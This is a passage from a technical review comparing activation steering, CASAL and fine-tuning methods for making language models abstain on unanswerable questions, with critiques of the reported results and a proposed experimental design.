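*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tests a steering vector under different instructions, using questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image. The researchers built the vector from 5,000 training examples, so the paper doesn't show how a vector built from only a few contrasts generalizes. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model had answered from the average for questions it had declined. They tested the vector on 900 new questions, with no added instruction and with three instructions placed either before or after the question.

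The vector raised the share of questions declined in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The researchers did not adjust the layer or strength for each instruction, so this is good evidence that a vector can carry over to new prompts. Without an added instruction, the increase was only 1.6 to 2.6 points for subjective and philosophical questions. In the conditions examined most closely, 2.0% to 4.9% of replies changed from declining to answering, which also shows that the effect was not constant.

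The evidence that this steering is selective is much weaker. None of the steered models declined any of 704 requests to describe an image, but those requests are very different from the test questions. Fine-tuned versions of the same models also declined no image descriptions, even though they declined up to 95% of the unanswerable questions without any added instruction. Passing this control therefore doesn't rule out blanket refusal on harder questions that do have answers.

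Answerable questions on the same topics would be a better control, but researchers also need to check whether the original answers were correct. Lim and colleagues use TriviaQA as an answerable control for their steering vectors and count every change from an answer to an abstention. Some of those changes may be improvements because the original answer was wrong.

*Dr. No* (2026) reports less even transfer with sparse-autoencoder features in vision-language models. Features chosen from one set of image questions strongly separated answerable from unanswerable examples in that set, but they were less useful for multiple-choice questions whose correct option was missing. For those questions, uncertainty in the model's output was a better signal. Features chosen from unanswerable maths problems transferred well to the maths parts of *AbstentionBench*. These results fit the idea that different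 kinds of unanswerable question require different checks.

### A signal that is easy to read but hard to use

A direction can separate two groups of questions perfectly and still be a poor steering vector. In the simple model, separation depends on how far apart the groups are along *v*, while steering depends on *w*·*v*.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The difference between the groups' average activations did too, but adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less and invent more answers.

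That result is a problem even for the simple model. The unsteered Gemma declined about 30% of the questions about invented things and answered those about real ones, so its average abstention score should have been higher for the invented things. Adding the difference should then have raised abstention, unless the scores were spread very differently in the two groups. The later layers must have responded to the vector in a more complicated way. The researchers suggest that the vector also captures differences in how the prompts are built, and that in the last layers a tendency to copy the name from the question outweighs the signal that the name is invented.

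They had more success with directions taken from the model's output weights. One direction favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% without making the model decline any of the 50 real questions. They then rotated this direction by 15 degrees towards one that favours refusal words, and tested the result on 115 harder questions.

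| Questions | Declined, unsteered (%) | Declined, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40 | 73 |
| Plausible invented facts (30) | 13 | 60 |
| Real things (55) | 0 | 2 |

This is one of the few cases in which steering raised abstention a lot while losing few right answers. The result is consistent with the threshold account, since lowering a threshold that is too high should lose few right answers if the two groups have widely separated scores. The unsteered model declined none of the 55 real questions, so the data can't show whether steering also improved the ranking.

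It is also unclear whether the rotation helped. In an earlier trial with 20 invented and 20 real names, the model abstained on 80% to 90% of the invented ones at every angle tested from 0 to 90 degrees, a difference of at most two questions. The researchers also warn against using the angle between a detecting direction and a refusing direction to predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same angle as Gemma, but it declined every question about an invented name without any steering.

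### Steering with familiarity in Gemma 4

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a far stronger effect from the same general method. The vector is Gemma-4-12B's average activation on questions about 42 well-known Polish athletes, minus its average on questions about 42 obscure and 42 invented ones. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about the well-known athletes and 73% of questions about the others.

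Steering towards familiarity eliminated abstention for well-known, obscure and invented athletes alike, and the model fluently made up biographies. Steering strongly the other way made it decline every question about the well-known athletes. The vector controls abstention almost completely, but at these strengths the model no longer abstains selectively. If the obscure and invented athletes all count as unknown, the model's abstention rate before steering was 49 percentage points higher for unknown athletes than for well-known ones, and it was no higher at either extreme.

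Brzezinka tested steering on the same athletes used to build the vector. Brzezinka also built a vector from some of the athletes and checked it on the rest. It separated known from unfamiliar names about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.80, but this check didn't include steering.

Brzezinka's results show why a familiarity vector might fail on a new subject or model. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities, so whether it abstains depends on more than familiarity. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real from invented names in all three. Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make these models abstain. A vector may have little effect on a model that represents this distinction but does not already decline questions.

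Probes trained on Polish questions also worked on English questions about the same names. On new names, the probes for the Polish Bielik models kept at least 98% of their AUROC when the language changed, while those for the two Gemma models kept 74% to 93%. Conditional steering would depend on detecting familiarity, and this detection can become less reliable when both the names and the language change.

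### Which errors does steering catch?

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests how well probes and steering vectors transfer between three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions about things of varying popularity. A probe transferred from one model to another achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. A transferred steering vector achieved only 30% to 79% of the gain in abstention on uncertain errors that the second model's own vector produced. Probes transferred more reliably than steering vectors, even though the models agreed only moderately about which questions they couldn't answer.

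In the same experiments, steering towards "unknown" turned far more of the uncertain errors than of the confident ones into abstentions. The Gemma model lost no more than five of its 644 right answers. All three models already abstained on more than half of the questions, so the right answers that remained were probably ones in which they had high confidence.

This is what the threshold account predicts, because uncertain errors should lie closest to the threshold and confident ones furthest from it. Stronger steering might reach the confident errors, but it would first make the model abstain on many questions it had answered correctly with less confidence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore suggests that steering has a weakness much like the one Cheang and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where the model kept giving wrong answers about subjects it knew well.

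## How do steering and abstention training compare on the same out-of-domain tests?

Few studies have tested steering and fine-tuning on the same new questions, and they haven't found a clear winner. In the most direct comparison, fine-tuned models abstained more than steered ones, both on questions they should have declined and on ones they should have answered, and the two methods were about equally selective. A hybrid method, which trains a model to reproduce the effect of steering, beat ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset, but most of that lead was already present on the training dataset.

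### Training one layer to imitate steering

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call the hybrid CASAL, short for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning. "Amortized" means that a single round of training replaces the steering that a developer would otherwise apply to every question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, it works as follows:

1. The model answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The rest, about 7% of TriviaQA, go unused.
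2. At layer 16 of 32, the researchers record the activation *a* at the last token of each question. The steering vector *v* is the mean for unknown questions minus the mean for known ones.
3. They train part of that layer to move its output by 4*v* on unknown questions and by −4*v* on known ones.

Training minimises the squared error

*L* = mean over unknown questions of ‖(*a* + 4*v*) − *â*‖² + mean over known questions of ‖(*a* − 4*v*) − *â*‖²

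where *â* is the layer's output during training and *a* is its original output. The loss involves no text, so the model never trains on the words "I don't know".

The opposite signs matter. Adding the same vector to every question would bring one group closer to its target and take the other further away, and the best constant push turns out to be zero. The layer can only reduce the loss by responding differently to known and unknown questions. If *p* is the probability that a question with a given activation is unknown, counting both groups equally, the ideal push is

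4(2*p* − 1)*v*

A question with *p* = 0.9 gets a push of 3.2*v* towards abstaining, one with *p* = 0.5 gets none, and one with *p* = 0.1 gets 3.2*v* towards answering. A single layer can only approximate this rule. CASAL is therefore closer to conditional steering than to plain steering, and it can do more than lower the model's threshold for abstaining.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues also estimate that training with CASAL takes about a thirtieth of the compute per token that LoRA takes, because CASAL trains only one layer. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the hallucination rates that competing methods reached with 12,800. The compute estimate leaves out generating the ten answers per question needed for the labels. The competing methods use the same labels, so this omission doesn't favour CASAL, but the saving on the whole process is smaller than the estimate suggests.

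### Does CASAL transfer better than fine-tuning?

Yang, Qiu and colleagues compared steering with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained all four methods on TriviaQA and tested them on EntityQA, the questions about players, films, cities and songs that Ferrando and others used to find entity features.

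| Tested on EntityQA | Hallucination rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Right answers to known questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1 | 29.8 | 80.8 |
| DPO | 18.3 | 22.0 | 87.4 |
| GRPO | 12.8 | 17.3 | 85.2 |
| CASAL | 11.7 | 13.8 | 95.8 |

CASAL did better than supervised fine-tuning and DPO on both kinds of error, which a difference in caution alone can't explain. Its lead over GRPO in the first two columns is within the reported margins of error.

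In this study, any reply to an unknown question counts as a hallucination unless it contains a phrase from a list of abstentions, so the abstention rate on these questions is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Selectivity can therefore be calculated before and after each change of questions. The table includes two milder changes, one from the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA to its web part and one between two groups of PopQA questions.

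| Selectivity (points), training questions → new questions | TriviaQA → EntityQA | TriviaQA, Wikipedia → web | PopQA, group 1 → group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48 → 47 | 61 → 49 | 63 → 55 |
| DPO | 65 → 60 | 63 → 50 | 64 → 56 |
| GRPO | 65 → 70 | 62 → 49 | 62 → 55 |
| CASAL | 72 → 74 | 71 → 56 | 64 → 57 |

CASAL's lead on new questions is much smaller in the milder tests, at 6 to 7 points on TriviaQA and 2 to 3 on PopQA. The table also suggests that CASAL's advantage comes mostly from learning the training task better, and that it transfers about as well as the other methods. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning was 24 points on TriviaQA and 27 on EntityQA. When the questions changed from Wikipedia to the web, CASAL lost 15 points and the other methods lost 11 to 13.

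The supervised fine-tuning run in the EntityQA experiment may also have been unusually poor. Its selectivity on the TriviaQA training questions was 48 points, compared with 61 in the Wikipedia-to-web experiment. The two experiments appear to use the same TriviaQA questions, because the untuned model's scores on them are identical in both tables. The other three methods' selectivity differed by no more than 3 points between the experiments.

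Yang, Qiu and colleagues also report that CASAL cut hallucinations on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%, but the 50.7% figure is unreliable. The untuned model's hallucination rate and accuracy in the EntityQA column (50.74% and 95.82%) are identical to its scores on the web part of TriviaQA in another table, and a third table lists its EntityQA accuracy as 88.59%. Any claimed improvement over the untuned model depends on this baseline, but the comparisons between trained models don't.

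The phrase list also makes the abstention counts less reliable. CASAL's over-abstention rate and its share of right answers add up to 110%, so about a tenth of its replies to known questions must have contained both a listed phrase and the right answer. One listed phrase, "difficult to", can easily appear in a normal answer. The list as printed also lacks "unable to verify", which appears in several of the paper's examples of abstention. Judged by right answers alone, CASAL still does best, since it failed to give the right answer to only 4% of known questions, compared with 13% to 19% for the others.

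It is also hard to tell how strong the competing methods were. The appendix describes DPO pairs in which an answer is always preferred to an abstention. Training only on such pairs would teach a model never to abstain, yet the DPO model abstained on 82% of unknown questions, so the actual training data must have differed from this description.

All four methods learned from the same labels, so the experiment compares training signals, which are target activations for CASAL and text or rewards for the others. It doesn't show whether a vector built from a few narrow contrasts generalizes better or worse than fine-tuning on broad data.

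### Adding the vector at run time

Yang, Qiu and colleagues also compare CASAL with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the usual method of adding a mean-difference vector while the model runs. They applied each method at different layers in turn. Both lowered hallucination rates by similar amounts and worked best in layers 10 to 20, but CAA harmed answers to known questions more. At layer 30, it reduced accuracy on those questions from about 90% to about 10%.

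This is weak evidence against steering. A developer would have little reason to steer at layer 30, where both methods worked less well. The paper is also inconsistent about CAA's over-abstention rate. According to the text, it rose significantly in the later layers, but according to the figure caption, it stayed at about 10% to 15% throughout. If the caption is right, steering at layer 30 must have made the model give wrong or garbled answers instead of declining. The paper also doesn't compare the two methods at the same abstention rate, and it leaves CAA out of the EntityQA test.

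### Abstaining from a named subject

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) provides a more direct comparison, but for a different kind of abstention, in which models are made to decline all questions about a chosen concept, such as rivers. A model that has learned this properly should also decline questions about the Nile, a sub-concept, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. The 394 chosen concepts come from YAGO, a public database that arranges things in a hierarchy.

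The researchers in this study decide which subject the model should avoid, so the model doesn't have to recognise its own ignorance. The study is still useful because it tests steering and fine-tuning on the same change of subject and includes questions the model should answer.

Its conditional steering uses one vector to detect questions about the concept and another to make the model refuse. The refusal vector comes from 128 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so it represents safety refusals. The table shows average results across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Selectivity here is the share of sub-concept questions the model declines minus the share of related questions it wrongly declines.

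| Method | Declined, concept itself (%) | Declined, sub-concepts (%) | Wrongly declined, parent and sibling concepts (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 78 | 54 | 21 | 33 |
| Prompt with six examples | 92 | 72 | 33 | 39 |
| Conditional steering | 87 | 61 | 14 | 47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87 | 79 | 31 | 49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 63 | 46 | 15 | 31 |

Vasisht and colleagues report that abstention fell by 21 to 26 points on sub-concepts for prompting and steering but by only 7 for supervised fine-tuning, and the results for individual models confirm this. They also say that prompting and steering abstained more than fine-tuning on the concept itself, but steering abstained more only than DPO and tied with supervised fine-tuning at 87%.

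Fine-tuning generalized further to sub-concepts, but it also made the models wrongly decline more than twice as many questions about parent and sibling concepts. Steering and supervised fine-tuning were nearly equally selective, and each was ahead on two of the four models. Their *d′* values, calculated from the average rates, were also close, at about 1.4 for steering and 1.3 for fine-tuning. The methods differed mainly in how readily the models abstained.

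Vasisht and colleagues nonetheless conclude that supervised fine-tuning offers the best trade-off. They prefer methods with a smaller gap between the share of sub-concept questions a model declines and the share of parent and sibling questions it answers. This gap measures whether the two kinds of error are balanced, so a model that declined half of all questions at random would have a gap of zero.

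A second experiment, on 156 combined concepts such as drinking alcohol in parks, shows the weakness of this measure. The gap made steering look best and supervised fine-tuning worst. Steering declined 73% of questions about narrower versions of the combination and 36% of those it should have answered, while fine-tuning declined 90% and 52%. Selectivity was again almost the same, at about 37 points for steering and 38 for fine-tuning.

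Fine-tuning also had an advantage on sub-concepts because its training data included more questions about them. For each concept, the fine-tuned model learned from 20 questions about the concept and 20 about its sub-concepts. The detection vector used 15 and 5, some of them only to choose the layers and cut-off. This may partly explain fine-tuning's smaller drop. However, the fine-tuned Llama abstained as often on distant sub-concepts as on close ones, while steering and prompting worked less well on distant ones.

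Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety refusals, nearly eliminated abstention with both methods. Vasisht and colleagues reworded questions about 30 of the concepts using ten known jailbreaks and counted the worst result. Abstention by Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.3% with either steering or supervised fine-tuning, but a prompt with six examples still produced abstention on 67% of questions.

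### Which version of steering makes a fair rival?

Comparing fine-tuning only with a plain vector would underrate steering, because a plain vector pushes the model the same way on every question. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows how much applying the vector selectively can improve steering. The paper steered three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, either on every question or only on those flagged by a probe, and compared the two methods at strengths where both lost the same share of right answers.

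| Uncertain errors turned into abstentions (points) | Plain vector | Vector with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 17 |

The condition helped in all three models and doubled the effect in Qwen. The researchers computed each vector on one half of PopQA and tested it on the other, so these gains may not carry over to a new dataset, and the probe could fail there too. They did not compare against a fine-tuned model.

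*IDEEA* (2026) also steers conditionally, grouping activations into clusters and picking a steering direction to suit each question. It compares this method with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to selected attention heads. On a truthfulness test, ITI made Llama 2 7B more truthful, but the model then refused to answer 31% of the questions. The cluster-based versions largely avoided these refusals.

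The strength of a steering vector matters as much as its design. Lim and colleagues combined the vectors for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises into one, which made Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B abstain on 88% to 93% of answerable TriviaQA questions that they had previously answered. The researchers deliberately chose a strength with close to the maximum effect on answerable questions. The result shows that the vector transfers to a new dataset, but it is little evidence of how selective the vector would be at a lower strength.

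Abstention training should also be compared with a good prompt. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and tested it on HellaSwag, the commonsense test used by Feng and colleagues. The model chose correctly on 68.2% of questions, counting abstention as one of the options. The untrained model scored 70.2% with a prompt that offered abstention and 78.4% with a calibrated version of that prompt. Training on αNLI, a different commonsense test, gave 72.6%, so the learned abstention transferred but was no better than careful prompting.

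Steering should be judged by the same test. *Dr. No* compares an abstention prompt with and without steering by sparse-autoencoder features on three sets of image questions. Adding steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions in all three sets. In one set, that accuracy rose from 68% to 91%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 76% to 44%. The average of the two accuracies improved in only one set.

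### The missing experiment

The table lists the comparisons that tested a steering method and fine-tuning on the same out-of-domain questions. Each pair of numbers gives the abstention rate, then the over-abstention rate.

| Change of questions | Steering-based (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Data and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA to EntityQA | CASAL: 88 / 14 | Supervised: 77 / 30; DPO: 82 / 22; GRPO: 87 / 17 | Same labels for all; CASAL trains part of one layer, at about a thirtieth of LoRA's compute per token |
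| Concept to sub-concepts | Conditional vector: 61 / 14 | Supervised: 79 / 31; with DPO: 46 / 15 | Vector: 40 questions per concept and 128 general pairs; supervised: 1,920 examples per concept |
| Combined concepts to narrower ones | Conditional vector: 73 / 36 | Supervised: 90 / 52; with DPO: 60 / 31 | Fewer questions available per concept |

None of these experiments compares an ordinary steering vector with R-Tuning on questions that a model can't answer. A study that did so would use one model and one set of labels, based on ten sampled answers per question, to build a plain vector, a conditional vector and an R-Tuned model. The baselines would be the untuned model and an abstention prompt. Including CASAL would help separate the effect of training on activations from the effect of changing the weights at all.

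A comparison should vary both the amount and the variety of training data. Steering usually uses tens or hundreds of examples and fine-tuning uses thousands, so a difference in results could come from the method or the data. Training every method on 64, 640 and 12,800 questions would separate the effect of the method from the effect of data size. Researchers could then fix the number of questions and draw them from one subject or many to test whether broader data improves transfer.

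The tests should change the subject, dataset, prompt and kind of unanswerable question one at a time. Each test needs matching questions that the model can answer. For factual questions, researchers should report errors about familiar and unfamiliar subjects separately. Cheang and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely helped with errors about familiar subjects, so a method could look better simply because a test contained fewer of them.

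The easiest way to match the rates is to adjust the steering vectors to the fine-tuned model, because a vector's strength is much easier to change than how often a fine-tuned model abstains. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. If the R-Tuned model declines 20% of the known questions in a test, researchers can adjust each vector until the steered model also declines 20% of them, then compare how many unknown questions each version declines.

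Comparisons should also include results with the steering strength fixed at the value chosen on the training dataset, since a developer can't adjust it for every new subject. A method might rank new questions well but put the threshold in the wrong place. In *You Only Pass Once*, for example, an abstention score learned on αNLI still had an AUROC of 0.93 on HellaSwag, and the researchers traced the loss in transfer to the answers and the decision rule.

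Che and Li found that phrase lists can overcount abstentions in steered replies, so a judge should record separately whether each reply abstains and whether it gives an answer. A second pass that forbids abstention would show whether training or steering had damaged the model's knowledge.

The tests must also be large enough. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between abstention rates of 70% and 75%, a study needs about 1,250 unknown questions for each method. Fewer could be enough if the study compares the two methods' responses to each question.

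The results would help explain how the methods work. If fine-tuning relies on the same signal as a probe, the R-Tuned model and the conditional vector should succeed and fail on the same new subjects. If R-Tuning mostly lowers the threshold for abstaining, a plain vector should match it once their over-abstention rates are equal. If R-Tuning kept an advantage on new kinds of unanswerable questions, that would be evidence that training taught the model something these vectors can't supply.
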